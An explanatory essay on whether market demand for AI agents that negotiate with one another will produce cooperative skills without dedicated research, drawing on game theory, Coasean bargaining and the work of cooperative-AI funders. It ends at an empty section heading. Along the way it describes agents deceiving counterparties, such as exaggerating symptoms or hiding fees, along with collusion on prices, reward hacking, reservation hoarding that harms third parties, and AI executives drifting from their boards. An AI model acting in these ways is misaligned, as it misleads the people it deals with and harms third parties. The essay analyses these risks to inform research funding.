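# Will commercial demand for AI agents that deal with one another produce cooperative skill without dedicated research?

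## The question and the ideas it depends on

Cooperative AI is the study of how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed it as a field in its own right in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, arguing that AI research had concentrated on the intelligence of single systems and should also study the ability of groups to work together. Companies have since begun to sell AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and can take actions such as sending offers or making payments. The person or organisation an agent acts for is called its principal.

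As more of these products deal with one another, companies may find it profitable to build part of what the field set out to study. People disagree about how large a part. Commercial demand may produce the skills agents need to cooperate, or some of those skills may come only from dedicated research, meaning work funded to improve cooperation itself rather than a product for sale.

### Two agents and a hotel room

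Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent for a central room at no more than $300 a night, and the agent negotiates with a hotel's agent. The hotel will accept no less than $180. Any price between those figures leaves both sides better off than no deal, and the $120 difference is the surplus, the total gain from the deal. If free cancellation is worth $30 to the traveller and costs the hotel $10, the agents can raise the surplus to $140 by adding it to the deal. Enlarging the surplus is called creating value, and getting a larger share of it for one's own side is called capturing value.

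Besides price, 4Hoteliers, a hotel-industry site, lists availability, loyalty status, cancellation terms, payment and proof of identity as things to settle. Hotels already have software that adjusts rates to demand, and Hospitality Net's *How Generative AI Commerce Will Upend the Hotel Booking Game?* suggests that the same software could set limits on what a hotel's agent can negotiate, such as a minimum rate.

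Haggling of this kind is still mostly a forecast. According to Hospitality Today's *The machine shops the rate. The guest just approves it* (2026), agents can search booking sites and compare rates, but a person approves the purchase, and negotiation between machines is "still arriving, not arrived". One platform tried letting people buy inside the chat, but almost nobody did, so it sent buyers back to the merchants' own sites. The hotel trade body HSMAI (2026) also describes full agent-to-agent booking as far from today's reality, but expects it to come sooner than its readers think and to grow in corporate travel before leisure travel. That order would fit current practice, since hotels have so far negotiated mainly over group and corporate contracts. McKinsey (2025) presented direct negotiation between a traveller's agent and a hotel's agent as a scenario. These sources offer trade-press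 and consultancy opinion rather than transaction counts.

If agents do start haggling like this, someone will have to pay for each skill they need. The company that sells the traveller's agent has a clear reason to make it understand what the traveller wants, because a disappointed traveller can switch. The hotel will pay for an agent that fills rooms at good rates. Card networks earn money when payments clear, and Hospitality Today reports that by early 2026 the major networks were clearing payments started by agents. It is harder to say who would pay for an agent that can back down from a stand-off over the last $10 without losing the room, or for one that takes account of people outside the deal.

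### Four cooperative capabilities

Cooperative competence means the skills that help agents reach outcomes that are better for everyone involved. Dafoe and colleagues divide it into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They show what each one adds using small two-player games, in which numbers represent how good a result is for each player.

Understanding means properly taking into account the consequences of one's actions, what others will do, and the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. In Dafoe and colleagues' example, one researcher is happy to work on either of two problems as long as a colleague joins in, and the colleague strongly prefers one of them. If the first researcher doesn't know this, they may end up working on different problems, leaving both worse off. The commercial counterpart is a personal assistant that learns its user's preferences.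 This is only half of what the hotel case requires, because the traveller's agent would also benefit from knowing what the hotel cares about.

Communication helps when knowing each other's preferences is not enough. In the game Stag Hunt, two hunters each get 1 if both go after the stag. A hunter who goes after it alone gets −1.2, and a hunter who settles for a hare gets 0 whatever the other does. Going for the stag is the better choice only if the probability that the other hunter does the same is above 1.2/2.2, or about 55 per cent. The hunters can solve this problem by saying "stag", since neither gains by lying about it. Companies long ago paid for a simple version of this capability in the fixed message formats that computers use in e-commerce. Those formats work within the trade that engineers wrote them for. Talk is less reliable when interests conflict, because each side may gain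 from misleading the other.

Commitment is a promise or threat that others have reason to believe. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which can stand here for a traveller who promises to turn up and a hotel that promises to hold the room:

| | Hotel keeps its word | Hotel breaks its word |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller keeps their word | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Traveller breaks their word | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

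Each cell lists the traveller's result first. Each side does better by breaking its word, whatever the other does (1.5 rather than 1, or 0 rather than −0.5), so both break it and get 0. More information does not help, because both sides already know everything about the game, but a conditional commitment does. If the hotel can bind itself to hold the room if and only if the traveller keeps the bargain, the traveller gets 1 for keeping it and 0 for breaking it, and so keeps it. Dafoe and colleagues list credit cards and consumer protection law among the devices that already solve part of this problem for ordinary buyers and sellers.

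Institutions are the rules, norms and conventions that shape how the players deal with one another, from informal habits such as which side of the road to drive on to formal bodies such as courts. Ratings on eBay or Amazon are a commercial example. They make a seller's record something valuable that the seller can lose by cheating. Dafoe and colleagues observed in 2020 that such systems were already common and useful in the private sector, but that researchers still needed to find out how different designs compare. A market can therefore supply an institution without anyone having shown that it is a good one.

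All these examples predate current AI agents. They are good evidence that customers will pay for some form of every capability, but weaker evidence about the harder forms, such as commitments between strangers' agents over terms that no card network covers.

Improving these capabilities can also do harm, and Dafoe and colleagues devote a section to the downsides of their own proposal. A group that cooperates better may do so at the expense of people it excludes, as when sellers collude. The paper cites research in law and economics suggesting that pricing software could raise the risk of collusion even where firms never communicate. Some cooperative skills can be used for coercion. An agent that understands the other side knows its weak points, and a device that makes promises believable also makes threats believable.

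In the game of Chicken, one act can serve both uses. Each driver would rather go straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves. A driver who can prove that their steering wheel is locked makes the other swerve, which prevents the crash and wins the game.

Dafoe and colleagues answer these worries with the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative competence tend to make people better off overall. One of their arguments is that gains in coercive skill on both sides tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons, while gains in cooperative skill add up. Much depends on whether the gains are widely shared. A hotel chain can afford a stronger negotiating agent than most of its guests can, and in that case the gains in coercive skill don't cancel out. Dafoe and colleagues leave open when the benefits outweigh the harms.

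### Whose interests meet in a deal

Agents can "work together" in situations that have little in common, and evidence from one of them may say nothing about another.

A single-principal team is a group of agents that one principal runs towards one goal. A hotel chain might use one agent to forecast demand, another to set rates and another to answer guests. The agents may misread one another or do the same job twice, but they have no conflicting interests to reconcile as long as each does what the chain intends. In 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's joint funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, described most present-day uses of several agents as teams of this sort.

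An agent that buys from a fixed-price shop deals with a different principal but has nothing to negotiate, so the skills it needs are finding, comparing and paying. Hospitality Today points out that many of the usual sales techniques lose their effect on a machine, which treats $199 as a dollar less than $200 and a line about the last room left as one more piece of data. Fixed prices can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. In the hotel example, if the hotel posts its room at $240, the traveller and the hotel each gain $60. If it posts $320, the traveller's agent moves on to another hotel, and the two lose a gain of $120 that they could have shared.

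In a multi-principal interaction, such as the negotiation over the room, the agents act for different principals whose interests partly conflict, so they have reason both to reach a deal and to mislead each other. Dafoe and colleagues call coordination between a person and that person's own agent "vertical" and coordination between several principals "horizontal", and they consider the horizontal kind central to the field. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which makes grants in the field, takes the same view in *Research Grants 2025* (2025). It considers failures of cooperation between agents with different objectives the most important, and it gives much less weight to research in which all agents share one goal. Strong sales of agent teams that share a goal therefore do not settle whether companies will supply the horizontal cooperative skill that the field mainly cares about.

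The counterparty is the other side of a deal, so the hotel is the traveller's counterparty and the traveller is the hotel's. A third party is anyone else the deal affects. Economists use the term externality for a cost or benefit that falls on people who take no part in the decision. The same person can be a counterparty to one deal and a third party to another. A guest who books a room is the hotel's counterparty, but if the agents of several hotels settle on a common rate of $280, the guest is a third party to that arrangement and bears the cost.

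The distinction affects who will pay for cooperative skill. A counterparty who dislikes the terms can refuse them, and an agent that drives every counterparty away is of little use to its owner. Third parties have no offer to refuse, so unless a law, a platform's rules or the principal's conscience protects them, the company selling the agent loses no sale by ignoring them.

### Neglectedness, and what a firm can charge for

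Whether companies will supply these skills matters to charitable funders choosing which causes to support. *Strategic Cause Selection*, from the large grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, describes three tests for choosing a cause. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Tractability is whether more money would bring progress. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem already gets from donors, governments and businesses. Its example is medical research, where cancer receives about a hundred times as much money as tuberculosis but kills about eight times as many people.

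The reason for the test is diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar achieves less. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, estimates the good that one more person or dollar would do by multiplying three factors: the benefit of solving the problem, the fraction of it that doubling the effort would solve, and the proportion by which the extra person or dollar increases existing effort. An extra $1 million doubles the effort in a field that spends $1 million a year and adds 0.1% in a field that spends $1 billion.

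A skill that companies will build anyway therefore scores low on neglectedness. The Cooperative AI Foundation says it tries not to fund work that would soon happen without its support, and that it would be unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results. Coefficient Giving, however, also funds crowded areas when they are important enough, so a low score does not always rule a cause out. 80,000 Hours says neglect is a good sign only where others have neglected the problem for bad reasons.

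Commercial work is hard to count because companies seldom set out to solve the problem as a funder would state it. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort and gives the example of ageing, where most progress probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. It counts such effort under solvability rather than neglectedness, reasoning that others will already have tried many of the promising approaches. Either way, plentiful commercial work weakens the case for a grant.

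Whether firms develop a cooperative skill depends on the difference between its private and social value. Its social value is what it is worth to everyone, less any harm it does. Its private value is the part the seller can charge for, and a firm will spend no more than that to develop it. Suppose a better way for agents to make promises to one another would have a social value of $100 million, and a firm could charge for a tenth of that. The firm would spend up to $10 million on it. If the work costs $30 million, no firm will do it, even though it would make the world $70 million better off.

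Firms can often charge for only a small part of the benefit. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, concluded that producers captured only a "minuscule fraction" of the social returns from technological advances between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the benefit went to consumers. The summary in NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) puts the innovators' share at about 2.2 per cent. That figure follows from an estimate that innovators captured 7 per cent of the gain in the first year and that their profits then shrank by 20 per cent a year, as patents ran out and competitors copied them.

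American firms kept inventing throughout those years, because a small part of a very large benefit can still exceed the cost, so this average does not show that markets fail to innovate. The variation between industries is more useful here. Makers of patented drugs may keep a large part of what their products are worth, whereas better weather forecasting depends on public knowledge that nobody can own. Likewise, a developer would probably keep more of the value of an agent that gets its user better hotel rooms than of an open standard that lets any two agents trust each other's promises.

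Private value can also exceed social value. An agent that talks the hotel down by a further $20 is worth up to $20 to the traveller, but the hotel loses the same amount. Customers will pay for that skill even though it does not increase the total surplus.

### Three possible answers

One answer is that markets will supply the skills. People and firms will stop using agents that lose good deals, break promises or get into pointless disputes, so developers will fix these faults to sell their agents. This depends on customers being able to notice the faults and on better agents earning enough to cover the cost of fixing them.

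Another idea is that markets will supply much of this cooperative skill but leave predictable gaps. The gaps should appear where the benefits of a skill spread to competitors or third parties, and where failures are so rare that customers don't see them before buying. If so, a funder could find the gaps in advance by asking who would pay for each skill.

The remaining answer is that markets will pay for the wrong skills. Customers may want agents that capture value, make effective threats or help sellers keep prices up, and some of the spending on agents that deal with one another would then make those dealings worse. A company's investment in negotiating agents may therefore add to the work left for grant funders, whereas under the other two answers it reduces that work.

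## The case that markets will supply the skills

The optimistic answer is that companies will pay for cooperative skill because they can't sell agents without it. In its strongest form it rests on four premises:

1. An agent that fails to reach good deals loses customers, so companies that sell agents will spend money on reaching agreement.
2. Most of the skills involved, such as working out what others want, communicating clearly and planning, are general abilities that AI laboratories already fund.
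3. Repeated dealing, reputation and platform rules reward honesty.
4. Trading partners need shared protocols, which are common technical rules for exchanging messages and payments, so even rivals have reason to build them together.

Defenders of this answer each rely on only some of the premises, and none claims that sales alone would be enough. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, relies mostly on competition between sellers. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making an AI system do what its principal wants), has argued that cooperation between AI systems needs little dedicated research. A group of economists expects agents to make bargaining much cheaper.

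### Customers can leave a bad agent

Suppose the traveller's agent refuses to go above $170 for the hotel room, just below the hotel's minimum, and loses the room. The traveller sees that something went wrong and tries another company's agent next time. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, expects this kind of switching to be the main force that keeps agents loyal to their users. He points out that the number of developers is growing, costs are falling and many other firms can adapt existing models. He also thinks an agent ties its users down less than a social network does. When switching is very easy, he argues, users soon notice and drop agents that exploit them.

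Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, agree that people will want agents that are capable, know their preferences and serve them faithfully. They are less sure how much people will pay. Human agents often earn a percentage of the sale, and they can earn a great deal when they compete against another human agent and one side must lose, partly because the best agents are scarce. Companies can copy software at almost no cost, which pushes its price down. The price could still rise with the stakes if extra computing power produced better results. Otherwise sellers may give agents away and earn money from advertising. They would then have to please advertisers as well as travellers, and the threat of losing one traveller would influence them less.

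Krier's argument is stronger for agents that users bring with them than for agents that platforms provide. Shahidi and colleagues call the first kind "bring-your-own" agents, which users take from site to site, and the second kind "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform can use its own agent to steer people towards the options it prefers, and a user who wants to stop using that agent may have to leave the platform too.

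Customers also notice a lost deal more easily than a poor one. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* notes that users cannot tell whether an agent found the best offer, and that its maker has no incentive to show them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 46 per cent of the employees asked said they would pay for an agent that traded their belongings, yet people with a weaker model got worse deals without noticing. Competition should therefore do more to weed out agents that fail to reach deals than agents that accept bad terms. This prediction would be wrong if customers stay with agents that keep losing them good deals, or if the best-selling agents are those that win larger shares but break off more negotiations.

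Companies may have to invest in agents' negotiating skills well before agents match human ability. In Germany, how soon a patient sees a doctor can depend on the urgency of the case and the type of insurance. If the patient and the practice each have an agent, the agents must agree on a time, and their developers will need data from many such exchanges to train them. This is a good reason to expect spending on negotiation, but a weaker reason to expect spending on cooperation, because the patient's agent can get an earlier appointment by exaggerating the symptoms. A developer that rewards early appointments in training may teach its agent to exaggerate.

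### Many of the skills are general ones

An agent can't shop well unless it works out what its user wants, and Shahidi and colleagues treat this as a central design problem. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and the time it takes, but a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the schools. The economists imagine an agent noticing that a buyer keeps favouring houses with large windows near parks, and inferring a taste for light and greenery that the buyer never mentioned. An agent with that skill might also infer that a seller cares more about a quick sale than the last $5,000. A laboratory that improves the skill for shopping would therefore also improve it for bargaining.

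Critch and Christiano have disagreed about how much can be left to this kind of progress. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, though no single person or system is the cause. In the story they argued over, automated companies trade with one another, and each board gives its automated chief executive more and more freedom for fear of falling behind. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but they never reach an agreement. Critch sees this as a failure of bargaining. He expects large companies to pay for systems that do what their owners want, so he thinks an extra researcher who cares about human survival would do more good by working on bargaining and joint governance.

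Christiano replied that a chief executive that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants is misaligned, and that an aligned one would explain to the board where things were heading. He agreed that the world would be better if people reached more mutually beneficial deals, but he thinks coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems closely resembles coordination among people. He therefore considers improving human institutions generally more valuable than research on multi-agent learning, in which several AI systems learn by interacting, or on computational methods for making group decisions.

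If Christiano is right, what people already know about contracts, courts and treaties applies to AI agents, and a funder has less reason to pay for a separate science of cooperation between machines. But his view supports only part of the case for markets. He accepts that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining, and AI companies do not sell courts or treaties. Critch thinks Christiano may underrate what technical work can do for human institutions. He gives the example of smart contracts, programs that carry out agreements automatically, which came from a technical idea and changed how some people cooperate.

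Optimists can add that capable, aligned systems could later do the research on cooperation themselves. That works only if people know where their systems are weak. Military leaders might see a system outperform them in many fields and wrongly assume it is just as good at making threats. The system could then advise them, in good faith, to commit to automatic retaliation. If the other side had done the same, a war could start too fast for anyone to stop.

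The claim about general abilities is wrong if new models keep getting better at coding, planning and understanding what their users want, but no better at reaching agreement with agents whose principals want something different. The claim would also be weaker if progress came only after developers trained models specifically on conflicts of interest.

### Honesty pays when dealings repeat

Suppose a hotel's agent gains $30 by hiding a fee from a traveller's agent. If the traveller's agent records the trick and the hotel loses ten later bookings worth $20 each, the hotel loses $200 and would have earned more by being honest. But if the hotel can reopen under a new name the next day, it keeps the $30 and loses nothing. The same holds for the German patient. A surgery that keeps finding one company's agents exaggerating can stop believing them, but only if it can tell which company they belong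 to.

Reputation depends on identity, which agents make harder to check. Shahidi and colleagues expect Sybil attacks, in which one party invents many identities to gain influence over a network, to become harder to detect as agents multiply. Platforms can require a log-in, but a banned user can open another account. Another remedy is a system that proves each account belongs to a unique person. The World Foundation uses iris scans to do this. Shahidi and colleagues say these systems can protect privacy but would need mass adoption and a large restructuring of existing services to have their full effect.

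A working system of identity, verified credentials and reputation would deter lies, and Shahidi and colleagues argue that it could also make it worthwhile to negotiate over purchases that are now too small to bother with. Krier adds automatic escrow for contracts that would cost more to enforce in court than they are worth. Software would hold the money until both sides have delivered. Platforms have a reason to provide these services, since fraud drives away the buyers and sellers they earn from. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to limit some actions or charge for them, for example by charging for each post so that agents cannot flood a site.

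Evidence that agents that mislead their counterparties earn more over many deals than honest ones, even on platforms with ratings, would count against the premise. So would evidence that owners can easily give an agent a new identity whenever its record becomes a burden. A weaker version of the premise could still hold if reputation worked between large companies, which can't easily change their names, but failed between strangers.

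### Rivals need a common language

A hotel's agent can't sell rooms to travellers' agents that don't understand it. Each company therefore gains when others adopt the same way of sending an offer or confirming a payment, and a company that refuses may lose customers. One precedent is robots.txt, a file in which a website states which parts of the site automated visitors may read. Shahidi and colleagues expect similar conventions for agents, including interfaces where sites publish their prices and permissions in machine-readable form.

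Large platforms may nevertheless do better by keeping rivals out. A platform that admits outside agents saves money on computing, but it loses information about its users and the chance to steer them. Shahidi and colleagues report that platforms are already using lawsuits, robots.txt rules and stricter terms of service to keep agents from their content. Platforms describe outside agents as taking value without paying for the data behind it, while the companies that make the agents see these restrictions as an attempt to monopolise access. Both may be right, so it is hard to predict from incentives alone which platforms will open up.

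A shared format also does not guarantee agreement, since two agents can exchange offers perfectly and still end up in a stand-off over the last $10. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* considers whether developers could agree in advance to build either separate but compatible systems that avoid costly conflict or a single joint system. It concludes that developers are in a better position to do this than their more far-sighted AI successors would be, but that a solution "does not seem guaranteed". It also finds that developers have at least weak reasons to prefer separate systems, although a joint one seems better for everyone else.

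The premise would be wrong if the largest platforms profited from shutting out rivals' agents and stayed closed. If rivals agreed on how to send a payment but on nothing that helps agents keep promises or settle disputes, the premise would hold for messages but not for most of cooperative competence.

### Coase's argument and its conditions

The economists' version of the optimistic case covers conflicts as well as trade. It draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many conflicts by private bargaining if transaction costs were low. These include the costs of finding the other side, negotiating terms and enforcing the agreement.

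Suppose a workshop earns $100 by running a machine at night, and the noise does $60 worth of harm to a neighbour. If the law allows the noise, the machine keeps running, because the neighbour will pay at most $60 for silence and the workshop wants at least $100. If the law gives the neighbour a right to quiet, the workshop can buy permission for between $60 and $100, and the machine still runs. If the noise did $150 worth of harm, the machine would stop in both cases. The law determines who pays, but the machine runs only if the gain exceeds the harm, and no regulator needs to know either figure.

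Transaction costs can prevent such a deal. If the neighbour has the right to quiet and making a deal costs $50 in fees and lost time, nobody will pursue a gain of only $40. The machine then stops, even though running it is worth more than the quiet.

Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents may very cheaply do the work behind these costs, such as learning prices, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies. An agent can hold many negotiations at once and begin them early. In one of their examples, an agent starts bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. Agents could also make new kinds of deal possible. For example, a job applicant may be afraid to ask about maternity leave because the question could put the employer off. If both sides committed their agents beforehand to ask every lawful question, with no penalty for asking, the employer would learn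 nothing about the applicant from the question.

Krier applies the idea to disputes that people now settle by regulation or leave unsettled. In his example, the parents of a child with asthma have an agent that asks diesel trucks for a fee to enter their street, and the delivery company's agent either pays or sends the truck another way. A similar but more limited commercial service already exists. Cloudflare, which helps websites manage their traffic, has introduced a feature that lets site owners charge agents for visits, so whoever sends the agents pays for some of the load they cause.

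Coase's result holds only under certain conditions, which Krier discusses at length. Rights must be clear so that the parties know who has to pay whom. In an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, he suggests that a noise limit could transfer the right at 11 p.m. Before eleven the neighbour would pay for quiet, and after eleven the party's host would pay for noise. Who holds a right at the start also affects who ends up richer. It can even change the outcome, since a poor farmer who needs cash may sell a factory the right to pollute when a richer farmer would have refused. Krier therefore leaves the starting rights to law and democratic politics.

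Everyone affected must also take part, which becomes harder as their number grows. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in a street, each of them can hold out for an absurd sum. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which homeowners privately enter the least they would accept and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that because all members would receive the same price, exaggerating would not increase anyone's payment and might prevent the deal. This is right for most members, but if everyone must agree and everyone gets the same price, the homeowner with the highest entry sets that price and may still gain by exaggerating. Krier also proposes a recurring tax on the value that people claim, which makes an exaggerated claim expensive to maintain.

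The parties also need reasonable information. *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) argues that Coasean approaches to externalities falter when people are uncertain or disagree about the harm. An agent can collect evidence on the effects of diesel fumes, but easy communication won't make the delivery company and the parents believe the same evidence.

So agents address the cost of bargaining much more directly than the other conditions. Even there, Krier calls very cheap negotiation at scale "a big assumption" in the interview. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question, and they have reasons for caution. When AI makes it almost free to send a tailored job application, employers may receive so many that they find it harder to choose well. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making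 search cheap, but it largely failed to. The Coasean hope would be mistaken if negotiation became cheap but the affected people still had no agents representing them, or if they had agents and the disputes continued anyway.

### What the optimists leave to others

Krier does not think a market of agents can run itself. He wants courts to enforce contracts when a company refuses to pay what its agent promised, and he wants the state to forbid some actions outright. He writes that a person who intends to release a deadly pathogen is not someone to bargain with. He also suggests vouchers, or a basic allowance of computing power, for people who could not otherwise afford a good agent. He is more confident in companies when it comes to technical faults, because he thinks markets generally give them good incentives to fix problems such as reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score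 well without doing what its developers intended.

In the interview, Krier also mentions a project on multi-agent coordination that he ran with a researcher at OpenAI through MATS, a fellowship for work on AI safety and governance. Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a paper he wrote with Nenad Tomašev and others. They argue that general intelligence may first emerge from groups of less capable agents with complementary skills, and that safety research has focused too much on single systems. They call for safeguards designed for such groups. Krier evidently thinks that deliberate work on what agents do together is compatible with his expectation that competition will make them loyal to their users.

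## The case that markets will leave gaps or pay for the wrong skills

The optimistic case assumes that a company can earn money from any skill that makes deals go better. Some critics reply that companies will spend too little on certain cooperative skills, others that they will spend freely on the wrong ones, and both could be true of the same agent.

### Rivals can copy the result

Suppose a company spends $3 million finding a kind of conditional offer that gets agents out of a stand-off without losing the deal. Its agent then uses the method in thousands of negotiations, and the other side's agent sees every message. A rival can work out the method from those messages for much less than $3 million and undercut the inventor. A company that foresees this may never start the work.

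Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why this problem is common in research. He treated invention as the production of information, which costs little to pass on, so any buyer can reproduce it and sell it. Customers can't judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have it. Research is also risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Large corporations can reduce the risk by running many projects, but Arrow concluded that private firms would still invest too little in research, especially in basic research, whose results are used mainly in further research.

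Richard Nelson had made a similar argument in 1959 and looked back at both papers in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006). According to his abstract, many of his points had held up. Basic research helps people make later inventions that nobody can predict, and it is better for everyone to be free to use the results. An explanation of why agents from different makers get into stand-offs would be a result of this kind, since every maker could use it.

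Arrow also tentatively inferred that markets are biased against major inventions, even when nobody copies them and the inventor can charge every user a royalty. Suppose arranging a booking costs $10 and competition keeps the price there. If a new method cuts the cost to $9, the inventor can charge $1 per booking and keep the whole gain. If it cuts the cost to $1, the inventor may earn most by letting the price fall to, say, $6 so that more people book, and customers then keep part of the benefit. A method that let strangers' agents make deals nobody attempts today would probably be a major invention.

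A skill is harder to copy when it depends on private data, such as a developer's records of millions of real negotiations. Underinvestment should therefore be worse for general methods and published findings than for skills that a company's agents learn from its own customers.

### Outsiders get the benefit

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes. Its user conveniently decides later where to eat and cancels the rest, but the restaurants lose business and other diners can't find a table. A developer that trained its assistant to hold one table at a time would spend money to make the product slightly worse for the customer.

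Product safety has the same problem. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people who aren't their customers unless courts or regulators make them pay for it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 vehicles with a possible brake fault, which could injure pedestrians as well as the people in the car. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, thought that pressure from courts and regulators was weaker for AI than for older industries such as pharmaceuticals.

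Sometimes the people harmed are other users of the same resource. Hammond and colleagues describe simulations in which agents built on 15 language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. Even with the most capable models, the agents kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases. The tests date from 2024, so current models may do better, but the agents' incentives have not changed, because each one keeps all of its extra catch and bears only part of the damage.

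### Some failures are too rare to affect sales

Suppose an agent has a fault that causes a dispute in one deal out of 100,000, and each dispute costs the user $500,000. The fault then costs $5 per deal on average. A small business that makes 50 deals a year would have such a dispute about once in 2,000 years, so its owner will see no difference between this agent and one without the fault. If the safer agent costs $1 more per deal, buyers who judge by experience will choose the faulty one and lose a net $4 per deal on average.

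The developer is more likely to notice the fault. If its customers make 10 million deals a year, it will see about 100 of these disputes. It has a reason to fix the fault if it has to pay some of the damages or can convince buyers that its agent is safer. A disaster that happens once in a decade across the whole market is harder to deal with, because neither buyers nor developers will have expected it.

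According to Askell and colleagues, the market handles safety risks well only when companies and consumers both have accurate information about how safe a product is and consumers are willing to pay for safety. Otherwise, people have to learn from accidents, which is a poor method when an accident could be catastrophic or irreversible. A company may also give too little weight to damage so large that it could never pay for it. Competition makes things worse if being first to sell a system is valuable. Each company can gain time by testing less, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same, although all of them would prefer a market in which everyone tested properly.

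### Standards pay only once others adopt them

Suppose ten companies sell agents, and each could add a procedure for settling disputes at a cost of $1 million. The procedure works only if both agents in a deal support it, so it earns each adopter $200,000 for every other company that adopts it. If all ten adopt it, each earns $1.8 million and ends up $800,000 ahead. A company that adopts it alone loses $1 million and breaks even only if five others follow, so the companies face a ten-player Stag Hunt.

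Companies have got past this obstacle for basic messages, because an agent that can't send an offer is useless. Other features are easier to postpone. In its 2026 joint call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation warned that protocols such as A2A (Agent2Agent, a common way for agents from different makers to communicate) are spreading quickly but tend to be designed more for usefulness than for security. Each new user makes a protocol more attractive to the next, so it can become very hard to replace before anyone has added the features it lacks. The foundation therefore favours testing and strengthening existing protocols over designing new ones.

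Hammond and colleagues tested what can happen when agents lack a shared convention. They trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, as in an Indian convention. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the pair with conflicting training failed in 31 of 40. The researchers created this conflict deliberately, and cars trained for the two countries would seldom meet on a real road. But agents that trade online regularly deal across borders, and two developers could easily choose conventions that work only among their own agents.

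### How funders state the position

The joint call applies this reasoning. The Cooperative AI Foundation issued it in June 2026 with four partners: Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation; Google DeepMind; ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency; and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. They expect market forces to address some of the safety problems of interacting agents but expect others to "fall through the gaps". They are offering up to $10 million in grants for work on those remaining problems.

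Reviewers judge each proposal on its scientific quality, cost, likely impact and "philanthropic fit", meaning whether a clear failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. Companies may join a project, but only universities, charities and similar bodies can lead one. The funders don't estimate what companies would do without the grants, so reviewers have to rely on their own judgement of a market that barely exists yet.

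The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes commercial product development from the foundation's grants, although the foundation welcomes open tools and basic research that may later have commercial uses. The foundation also excludes work that mainly increases what agents can do, including their general cooperative capabilities, unless it has a clear safety motivation. If a project's main result is a system that performs better at a task, adding a safety analysis afterwards doesn't make it eligible.

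This rule may seem odd for a foundation that promotes cooperative AI. The reason may be that companies already pay for general ability, or that agents who cooperate better with one another may do so at other people's expense, a danger Dafoe and colleagues raised in 2020. The list gives only general grounds for its exclusions, one of which is that others are already pursuing a topic, so the rule is weak evidence that the funders expect companies to supply cooperative skill.

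The funders also turn away solutions that need one principal to control all the agents, and methods for making an agent more cooperative that are tested only on single agents or pairs. They reject proposals that simply apply human reputation systems to agents, because agents, unlike people, can be copied or deleted. They do want research on topics such as settling disputes, ending broken agreements and detecting collusion. Someone buying a single agent has little reason to pay for research on most of these.

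### General ability may close some gaps and widen others

Hammond and colleagues, whose report helped to inspire the call, distinguish three ways groups of agents fail. Miscoordination occurs when agents that share a goal get in each other's way. Conflict, which the report defines broadly, occurs when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none, as when the traveller and the hotel lose the booking over the last $10. Collusion is cooperation that people outside the group don't want, such as price fixing.

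Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. In conflict and collusion, the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want for the group, so more capable agents may produce worse results. For instance, an agent that plans better may also find better ways to threaten. General progress may therefore not supply most cooperative skills, as optimists hope it will.

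*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that common protocols and better error handling can reduce miscoordination, but that conflict and collusion arise because agents gain from them. It claims that under some conditions agents will turn to conflict and collusion regardless of safety training. This claim assumes that agents maximise their own gain. It is less certain to hold for agents built on language models, which also pick up habits and norms in training.

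The neglect that Hammond and colleagues describe may be partly temporary. They think researchers have paid little attention to these risks partly because systems of many advanced agents are still rare, and most existing ones run in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses. Once many companies have agents dealing with strangers, some will run into the failures and pay to fix them. The mechanisms above suggest they will start with the frequent failures that hurt their own customers. Krier, who expects so much from competition, is one of the many contributors to Hammond and colleagues' report, although contributors did not have to endorse every claim.

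### Skills that only move money

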